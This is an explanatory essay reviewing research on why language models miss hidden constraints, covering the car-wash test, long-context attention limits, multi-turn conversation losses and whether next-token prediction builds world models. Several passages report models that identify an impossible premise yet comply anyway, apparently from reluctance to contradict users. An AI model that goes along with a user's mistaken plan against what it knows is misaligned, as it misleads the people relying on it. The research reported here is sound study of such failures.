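Car wash questions contain one misleading number. In July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, which included more than one such number. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and give figures that could be used in a calculation. The correct response is to point out that the plan can't work, without giving a schedule or result that assumes it can.

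Here, salience bias leads a model to do the calculation even though the task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided this error most often, in 54.8 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5 per cent. Eight of the 12 models avoided it in less than 30 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell as requests included more figures.

These scores overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers selected and rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them. The researchers say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate everyday error rates.

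The models often identified the trap in a question but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 per cent of its answers and avoided the trap in 27 per cent. The paper's higher figure, that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after identifying a trap, excludes the cases where it identified the trap and refused.

The researchers retested four of the models on the cases where they had noticed the problem but complied. When the researchers pointed out the problem directly, or asked about the relevant fact without the rest of the task, each model responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. So the models usually knew the fact. They may have been reluctant to contradict the user, which would suggest that post-training is the cause, since models learn to be helpful during post-training. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it doesn't compare models from before and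 after post-training.

Asking models to check whether a task was feasible greatly improved their scores. But every request in the benchmark was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would also have improved. Pairing each request with a version in which the same plan could work would show whether the models had become better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones.

### Newer models and a famous question

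Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put a similar question to consumer chatbots 51 times in May, using different models and settings, and 21 runs failed. GPT-5.5 answered correctly only with thinking on, while GPT-5.4 failed with it on or off. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, including extended thinking, but a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed with and without thinking.

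Horrocks tried most settings only once, so some results could be luck. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning first established that the car must be there, then treated the question as a riddle and changed the answer to "walk". In May, it still treated the question as a riddle but kept the right answer. The April mistake resembles those in Fascendini and colleagues' study of altered riddles, where models often looked for a trick that wasn't there.

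Because the question is now famous, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model would notice a similar constraint elsewhere. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, says the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. Horrocks's results show that this wasn't true of every model in May. But when Opper later put the question to a panel of models, one answer in favour of taking the car cited the published test results.

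Recent models do better on broader tests of easy questions. The best ones correctly answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions on a single try at Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026.

### Is the question fair?

Some people blame the question, because hardly anyone who needed to wash their car would seriously ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash. A listener who assumes the asker is sensible might look for a situation in which both options are possible. Perhaps the car is already there, or the asker wants to check the queue first, in which case "walk" is good advice.

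The same assumption can also support "drive". *The Car Wash Test* appeals to the conversational principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to provide the information that matters. A cooperative speaker would mention it if the car were already at the car wash. Since the speaker doesn't, the listener should assume that the owner has the car with them and wants to wash it, which leaves little or no sufficiency gap.

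Ambiguity also doesn't explain many of the models' answers. Some models warned about the trouble of starting and parking the car, which wouldn't make sense if it were already at the car wash. When Jo's prompt placed the car in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 70 per cent of the time. In the paired test, models missed presence constraints in questions where at least four out of five people agreed on the answer. The raters rated the versions with constraints about 4 out of 5 for naturalness on average.

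The complaint is more convincing for the car wash question itself. Li and colleagues left their own car wash scenario out of the paired test because it failed their checks with human raters, even after they rewrote it. The problem may have been with the version where walking was the right answer, but the failure is still a reason to give more weight to the 100 scenarios that passed than to the viral question.

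Chatbots could ask where the car is, but Chris Hay of IBM thinks users would soon find such questions annoying. A better reply might be "Drive, unless your car is already there", which answers the likely question and covers the unusual case. Tests that allow only "walk" or "drive" as answers can't credit this reply.

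## How well do models use the context they are given?

Models also miss facts that are stated explicitly in their context. If page 80 of a lease bans animals, a model given the whole lease may still help the tenant plan for a puppy. Some context windows now hold a million tokens, but a fact in the window won't necessarily affect the answer.

### How attention divides its weight

Attention scores each earlier token for how well it matches what the model is looking for at the current position, and softmax turns the scores into shares. If the relevant token scores r and the others score s₁, s₂ and so on, the relevant token's share is:

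exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Because of the exponentials, a token with a much lower score takes almost nothing, while one with an equal score takes an equal share. Suppose every unrelated token scores 12 less than the relevant one (an invented figure):

| Other tokens in the context | Share left for the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 32,000 unrelated tokens | 84% |
| 4 rivals with the same score | 20% |
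| 1 million unrelated tokens | 14% |

Four tokens that score almost as high as the relevant one do far more harm than 32,000 unrelated tokens, but the effect of a million unrelated tokens also adds up. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn to widen the gaps between scores.

### Rivals, filler and blank space

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how different kinds of surrounding text affected five small open models' ability to recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96 per cent of the time, even in texts of 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent in texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

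In shorter texts, the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the models' loss, while text length explained at most 8 per cent. Liu didn't alter the attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

The fall in accuracy makes the models look worse than they are. Some of the similar sentences gave a different code for the river, and nothing showed which code was right. Texts of 32,000 tokens had about 50 of these contradictory sentences on average, so a reader choosing at random would be right only 2 per cent of the time. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradictory code, the models were right at least 97 per cent of the time. But contradictions did more damage than they should have. One contradictory code should halve the probability of the right one, but it typically cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's to about a quarter.

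Long inputs can also make a model less accurate when it has no trouble finding the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the text of a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could copy out 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower than with short inputs.

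Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues used blank space as the filler, and when they hid the filler from attention but kept the problem and question just as far apart. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu disputes this because hiding the filler leaves a long gap unlike anything models see in training. In the secret code test, 32,000 tokens of hidden filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not reduce it. Blank space is also unusual, and 4,096 tokens of it lowered the same model's score on exam questions from 59 to 36 per cent. With visible neutral text, the model scored 57.5 per cent.

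Liu's objection doesn't explain the result with essays, which are ordinary visible prose, but it does suggest that part of the problem comes from the data models are trained on. The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the exam questions and Claude 3.5 lost 68. Both models were trained to predict the next token, so that alone can't explain the difference.

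### Why the middle is weakest

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* made position effects widely known. It found that models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle.

One cause is the causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a model training on every position of a text at once could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The mask gives early tokens an advantage because they can influence every later token, and those tokens pass the influence on. The last token has a different advantage. Its own information has a direct route to the prediction because each block of the network adds its result to the vector it received.

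Both effects appear in a simplified, untrained network with two blocks and four tokens. Suppose each token attends equally to every token available to it. The table gives each token's influence on the final position, first with attention alone and then with half of each block's output coming by the direct route.

| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
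| With the direct route | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this U-shape mathematically for deeper networks. It also reports that the pattern is present before training and that standard pretraining doesn't remove it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds that the way a model encodes position affects the shape.

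Training data also matters. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which the U-shape appeared when useful information was unevenly placed in the training data in a particular way, but not when the data lacked this bias. The architecture therefore seems to give models a tendency that training can strengthen or overcome.

The causal mask is the closest link between these failures and next-token prediction, since developers use it to make that kind of training efficient. BERT doesn't need one, because it is trained to fill in hidden words. But next-token prediction itself penalizes a model for ignoring useful facts in the middle of the context, because the model then predicts the text less well.

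That pressure is weak if distant information rarely helps a model predict its training text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists too little training at distant positions as one reason models use much less context than they accept. Training on longer stretches of text doesn't fully solve the problem, because in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), longer training windows improved performance up to a point and then made it worse.

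*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still have trouble using information in the middle of their input, even when the input is only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. It reports the same weakness in Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of options, so writing free-form answers one token at a time can't be the whole explanation.

### When the question and the fact share no words

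Many long-context tests hide a sentence in a long text and include a question about it in nearly the same words, so a model can pass by looking for matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this shortcut. In one example, the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so answering also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

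The researchers tested 13 models that accepted at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

To check that wording was responsible, the researchers also asked questions that shared words with the hidden sentence. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on these direct questions but 25.9 per cent on questions that needed two steps. Adding irrelevant sentences that repeated words from the question lowered accuracy further. For the two-step questions, the length of the text reduced accuracy more than the position of the hidden sentence did. Accuracy fell in longer texts wherever the sentence appeared, not just when it was in the middle.

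This fits how attention works. When the question and the right sentence share a word, the model can easily give that sentence a high attention score. It can match "Saxony" with "Semper Opera House" only if it has already connected them internally, which takes latent steps like those in the graph puzzles. Writing the steps out in a chain of thought helped, but accuracy still fell as the context grew longer. The reasoning models tested also scored below 50 per cent on the hardest questions at 32,000 tokens.

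Pretraining may encourage models to rely on matching words, since names and phrases often recur in real documents. Training to fill in hidden words would encourage this reliance too.

Even these questions help the model more than many real requests do, because they indicate what to look for. A tenant who asks for help choosing a puppy doesn't ask whether the lease allows one, so the model has to recognise without prompting that the pet clause matters. The same is true of a hidden constraint, except that here the fact is in the text. A test that asks directly about the clause can't show whether the model would have raised it unasked.

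### Current models with very long windows

By 2026, the best models had become very good at finding a distinct fact in a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on standard recall tests.

Finding one of several similar items is still difficult. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a retrieval task with eight related items hidden in each text, using inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The table gives average scores, weighted towards the longer inputs.

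| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 49.7 |

Both models still scored about 98 on learning a classification task from examples, even with inputs of up to a million tokens, so they could still use some of the context. Across all the tasks, increasing the input from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the average model's overall score by 24.3 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 8.5 per cent. A model pretrained to predict the next token can therefore handle very long inputs without a large drop in performance.

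Models have much more trouble when they have to combine facts from the whole input. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, each of 100 tables has three balls hidden under five cups. The input is a long list of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Only about one swap in 100 involves that table, and a person with pen and paper could track those swaps. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies on this task and two others like it.

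The same study tested whether models could learn a pattern from many observations, for example by predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. Longer inputs contain more games and should make this easier. Some models improved at first, but most got worse as the inputs grew.

The researchers told the models not to use code, and a short program could track the cups perfectly, so these results don't show what the models could do with a computer. The researchers also ran the leading models at a medium reasoning setting. In a separate test of open models, raising the limit on written reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 helped little further.

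Post-training seems to cause some of these failures. Yen and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron did substantially worse than the versions that had only been pretrained. Some used up their allowance by writing out every swap. Another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred a rule from two examples in which the answer matched the last number in the data, and ignored the rest. If next-token pretraining were the main cause of these failures, the models with no other training should not have done better.

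### One request spread over several messages

Conversations can cause errors at much shorter lengths. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

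In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original instruction at once. When all the pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. By the end of a full conversation, the model has everything it needs, unlike a medical chatbot whose user never mentions a symptom.

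The models became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared scores near the top and bottom of the range. Scores near the top were only 16 per cent lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between top and bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points with the temperature set to zero. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

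Repeating the information helped, but not enough. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a complete summary | 76.6 |

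The final summary contained all the information from the single message that had produced a score of 90.9. The earlier conversation must therefore have hurt performance in some way beyond making the facts hard to find. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how models' own earlier replies affected their performance on 48 tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 69 per cent of the time with its replies left in the conversation and 90 per cent without them. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 6 and 35 per cent. A third model, Llama-4 Scout, showed a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

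Next-token prediction could contribute to this problem. People usually stand by what they have just written, so a model that has learned to continue text may build on its own mistaken answer. Post-training could also be responsible if it mostly rewards complete answers to single messages. None of these studies compared models before and after post-training, so they can't separate the two explanations.

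Newer studies still find large losses. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several messages lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36 points. Adding discussion that didn't change the task lowered it by another four. But the strongest models lost little accuracy in programming, so the problem can be overcome in at least one field. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept following a user's instructions over long conversations. Gemini's accuracy fell by up to 12 per cent but was still relatively high after 50 turns.

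These results favour starting a new chat with all the details in one message when a conversation has gone wrong. Adding another correction to the old chat leaves the model's mistaken answers in its context.

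## Does predicting text build a model of the world behind it?

A lease that bans animals matters to someone choosing a puppy because the puppy will live in the flat. To use a fact like this, a model has to infer what follows from it. Some people think models learn such connections from next-token prediction, because what people write depends on how the world works. Others think models learn only which words tend to follow which.

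Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued for the first view using a detective novel. Near the end, the detective announces, "The murderer is", and the next token is a name. A model that has kept track of who had the key and who lied about the train can put most of its probability on the right name, so its loss is lower than that of a model that has learned only what such sentences usually look like and has to spread its probability over all the suspects. Training should therefore favour networks that keep track of the plot.

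A model could also get the name right by memorising the novel or guessing the least suspicious guest, so game records make a clearer example. An Othello game record lists up to 60 squares in the order the players filled them. The legal next moves depend on where each player's discs are, but the record never shows the board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so a model that nearly always predicts legal moves seems to need some way of tracking the board.

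But good prediction may need much less tracking than this suggests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid until it is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model allowing exactly the legal moves in every position would have recovered the whole structure of the game, but the example shows that a model that is nearly right may have recovered almost none of it.

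*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves a more general version. A model's internal state can lose any detail of the earlier text that doesn't affect the next token's probabilities, and the model's prediction of that token will be no worse.

### Which differences are worth keeping?

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out which situations an ideal next-token predictor must tell apart. A representation is "ecologically veridical" if it merges two situations only when they lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically every context in the training text. Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only with such a representation.

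Suppose a model reads that it rained on a street, that a pipe burst there, or that nothing happened, and then has to predict a report about the street. If reports record only whether the road is wet, rain and a burst pipe always lead to the same text, so the model can treat them as one situation without predicting any worse. It can't do the same with rain and nothing, because the reports differ.

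Suppose that one prediction in ten is about the road round the corner, which is wet after rain but dry after a burst pipe. If the two causes are equally common, a model that has merged them does best by giving "wet" and "dry" a probability of 1/2 each, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that kept them apart could predict the road's state with no loss. Merging them therefore adds an average of 0.1 bits per prediction across all the predictions in these two situations.

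A real network might still merge them if training favours simple representations. Dalla Riva models this preference as a charge of β for every bit of detail in the representation. It then pays to keep situations A and B apart when

JS(A, B) > β × h

where JS(A, B), the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average loss from merging them, and h is the number of bits needed to record which of the two it is. For two equally common situations, h is 1. With β at 0.05, the model should keep rain and burst pipes apart if the road round the corner comes up in one prediction in ten. If it comes up in one in a hundred, merging costs only 0.01 bits, and the model should merge them.

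So both sides of the dispute can be right about different facts. People write about rain and burst pipes differently in many ways, and a good predictor of internet text has to distinguish them. It may miss differences that rarely affect what people write. If two situations always lead to the same text, no training objective could separate them using that text alone.

This doesn't explain the car wash failures very well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself after Jo's follow-up question, so it could still distinguish arriving with a car from arriving without one.

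Dalla Riva also proves that no prompt can restore a difference that a model has lost altogether. A chain of thought can only help a model use the differences it has kept, though further training can add new ones. In one experiment, Dalla Riva trained tiny transformers on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. A model trained on code with the brackets removed predicted valid code no better than code with scrambled brackets. When a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, the model's loss was 0.46 lower on valid code than on scrambled code, and when all of it did, the difference was 0.78. The training data didn't label which code was valid. The theorem describes an ideal predictor and doesn't show that training a large network will produce one.

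### Finding the board inside Othello-GPT

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained only on game records, represented the board internally. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to read one particular fact from a network's activations. They trained the probe on the activations after each move to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. On new games, its predictions were usually right.

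A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a powerful probe might compute the board state itself from traces of the moves. The model might also make little or no use of the information, as with two of the models that Ma and Rui tested on rhymes.

Li and colleagues dealt with the second doubt by altering the activations until the probe read one of the discs as the other colour, then letting the model continue. The model now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. If the model had not been using this representation of the board to choose moves, changing it would not have produced the right new set of moves.

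Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues reduced the first doubt. They found that a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, could read the board if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Classifying them as black or white had worked much less well. A weighted sum is too simple to work out the board from the moves, so the network must have done most of that computation.

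### Keeping track of the odds

Often the text is consistent with more than one situation, and the best a model can do is track the probability of each. In Corielli's example, the probabilities after the symbols 0, 1, 0 were 0.8 for an alternator and 0.2 for a fair coin. Such a set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Adam Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained on sequences from sources with hidden states (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). One source had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's final activations closely reproduced this fractal, and the match was closer when the model's loss was lower. Evidence from a probe doesn't on its own show how the network used the belief states.

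In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the activations as a summary of everything in the past that helps with prediction. For example, predicting the next toss of a biased coin depends on how many heads and tails came before, but not on their order. Using probes, they recovered summaries of hidden causes from transformers, and the mixture of topics in a document from large language models.

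*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical reason to expect simple probes to work. It proves that, under idealised conditions, a next-token predictor's activations are approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the hidden concepts behind a text. The approximation is good only when the text nearly determines those concepts. The paper notes that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the words, which is another case of the sufficiency gap.

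Researchers have found similar structure in large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read a rough world map from the activations that place names produced. A study described in Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) found that several models internally separate commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, boiling an egg in a saucepan is commonplace, in a kettle improbable, in a sieve impossible and in a Tuesday nonsensical. A model can represent these differences and still not act on them, as the tests of salience bias showed.

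### A city with impossible streets

A probe can also make a model look more coherent than it is. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, north". The models never saw a map, but they learned to produce good routes, and 97 per cent of one model's routes were the shortest possible.

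Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned the map. Two taxis heading for the same destination can make the same turns from a junction, even if they reached it by different routes. A model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. The table shows how well three models did this, and how often they still produced a valid route when one in ten of their turns were replaced with random ones.

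| Routes in the training data | Probe finds the current junction | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions, adding a false street only when nothing else could explain a route. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors don't explain these false streets, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

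All three models were trained on next-token prediction, so the objective alone can't explain why two of them broke down after detours and one did not. The difference probably comes from the variety of routes in the training data. A model that has seen only efficient routes has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random walks can take any turn. But the random-walk model also had the most training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

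Tests with Othello gave a similar result. Li and colleagues had trained one model on championship games and another on synthetic games. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves, the championship model failed immediately, but the synthetic-game model kept playing almost perfectly. Experts avoid most legal moves, so records of their games cover only a small part of what can happen on the board.

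The same paper tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning training, so the result may not hold for current models.

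### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

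They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, cut into tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The correct formula is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five, distance didn't appear at all. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses led to the correct law every time.

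Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's path with the force at ten of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied, much as with the car wash.

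The most direct evidence about the objective comes from their work on Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. It had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, as one would expect from the critics' argument. They did not train a model with a different objective for comparison, so the result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

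The models' representations were incomplete but still useful. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves learned to identify which colour had more discs on the board with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one trained from scratch.

The orbit model's failure to learn gravity may have more to do with how its data was split into tokens than with next-token prediction. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random vector. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after 20 billion tokens, the model had learned only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, a model that can't tell how far apart two points are is unlikely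 to learn its law.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples so that it would learn to tolerate small errors in its own predictions. The method it learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to those positions and continued the curve, as in Kepler's account of orbits, but with a very short one it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's.

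A short context is enough because a planet's next position depends only on its last two. Over a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration caused by the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A model that can see only a few positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it has to learn the bend. These transformers were still predicting the next item in a sequence, so that task didn't prevent them from finding the force.

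### Parrots and job descriptions

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. People now often shorten this to the claim that a chatbot is "just a next-token predictor".

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that being a next-token predictor has no bearing on whether a system is intelligent or conscious, or has a model of the world, because the phrase describes the task the system was trained to do and not how it does it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but that tells us very little about how someone does long division. One reader added that a friend who can finish your sentences does so because they know you well.

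The reply is right that the label "next-token predictor" doesn't reveal how a model works. Vafa and colleagues' taxi models all had the same training objective, but only one of them handled detours well. The objective still matters, though. Dalla Riva's theorem uses it, together with the text, to identify which differences a model can lose without predicting any worse.

The parrot description combines a claim about mechanism, that language models only stitch together familiar sequences, with a claim about meaning, that their words don't refer to anything. Othello-GPT is good evidence against the first, at least as a general claim about next-token predictors, because a model that worked that way would have no internal representation of the board for researchers to alter. The claim about meaning is harder to test. Someone who accepts Bender's octopus argument can agree that Othello-GPT tracks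 the board and still deny that its tokens refer to discs.

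## Can models match the intuitive judgement of experts?

Experienced people often judge a case well without seeming to reason about it. An experienced nurse may look at a newborn in intensive care and know that something is wrong before any test shows it. Whether a model could learn this kind of judgement from text depends partly on how people acquire it.

The best-known account of expert intuition is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition commonly failed. They expected to disagree, but found that they agreed about when to trust intuition.

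### How experts recognise a situation

Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders, who have to act too quickly to list their options. The researchers expected them to compare two plans, but usually only one came to mind. The commanders recognised a familiar kind of fire, which suggested an action, then imagined carrying it out in that building. If it seemed likely to work, they did it. If it had a flaw, they changed it, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

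Experts' intuitive judgement combines quickly matching a situation to a familiar response with quickly checking that the response would work. In the car wash failures, models often seem to match "walk" to a short trip without checking whether walking would get the car washed.

Experts' pattern matching relies on a large memory. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. Herbert Simon, who helped make that estimate, concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

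From this, Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings probably meet the first condition, because they tend to show signs before they collapse. Share prices don't, because they would already reflect any public information that could predict them.

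A feeling of certainty doesn't make a judgement reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel sure of them.

### Does training on text meet the conditions?

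Kahneman and Klein wrote about human experts, but their conditions are easy to apply to language models. Pretraining meets both for predicting text, because writing is full of regular cues and the model gets an exact correction after every token, over trillions of tokens.

Next-token training corrects a model's prediction of what a doctor wrote next, whether or not the patient recovered, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model judges the patient. The model can still learn from outcomes that appear later in the text, as in a hospital record that runs from admission to discharge. But threads on health forums often end without anyone reporting whether the advice worked.

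Even recorded outcomes can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A model trained on his ward's records would learn that his predictions came true, as would a medical student who read them. Changing the model's training objective would not correct the error.

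Reinforcement learning can supply better feedback where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Few practical judgements can be checked this way, so models will probably be better at some kinds of judgement than others, as people are. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who are skilled with hard figures but may be much worse at spotting fraud. They call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals, who often can't tell where their skill ends.

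In a review of 136 studies that compared human judges with statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formulas did better in 63, the judges did better in eight, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas do well when cues are weak, largely because they apply the same cues in the same way every time. Language models aren't necessarily as consistent. In Bean and colleagues' study, a chatbot gave opposite advice to two people who had described the same brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words.

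### Can a skill be put into words?

An older objection is that text doesn't contain expertise. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on their speed, but few could state the rule, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

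The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar observations to criticize artificial intelligence. He argued that experts, unlike beginners, don't rely on rules. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the hill, the load and the sound of the engine. Adding more rules doesn't produce expertise, because each rule needs another to determine when it applies. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some features of a situation stand out as important.

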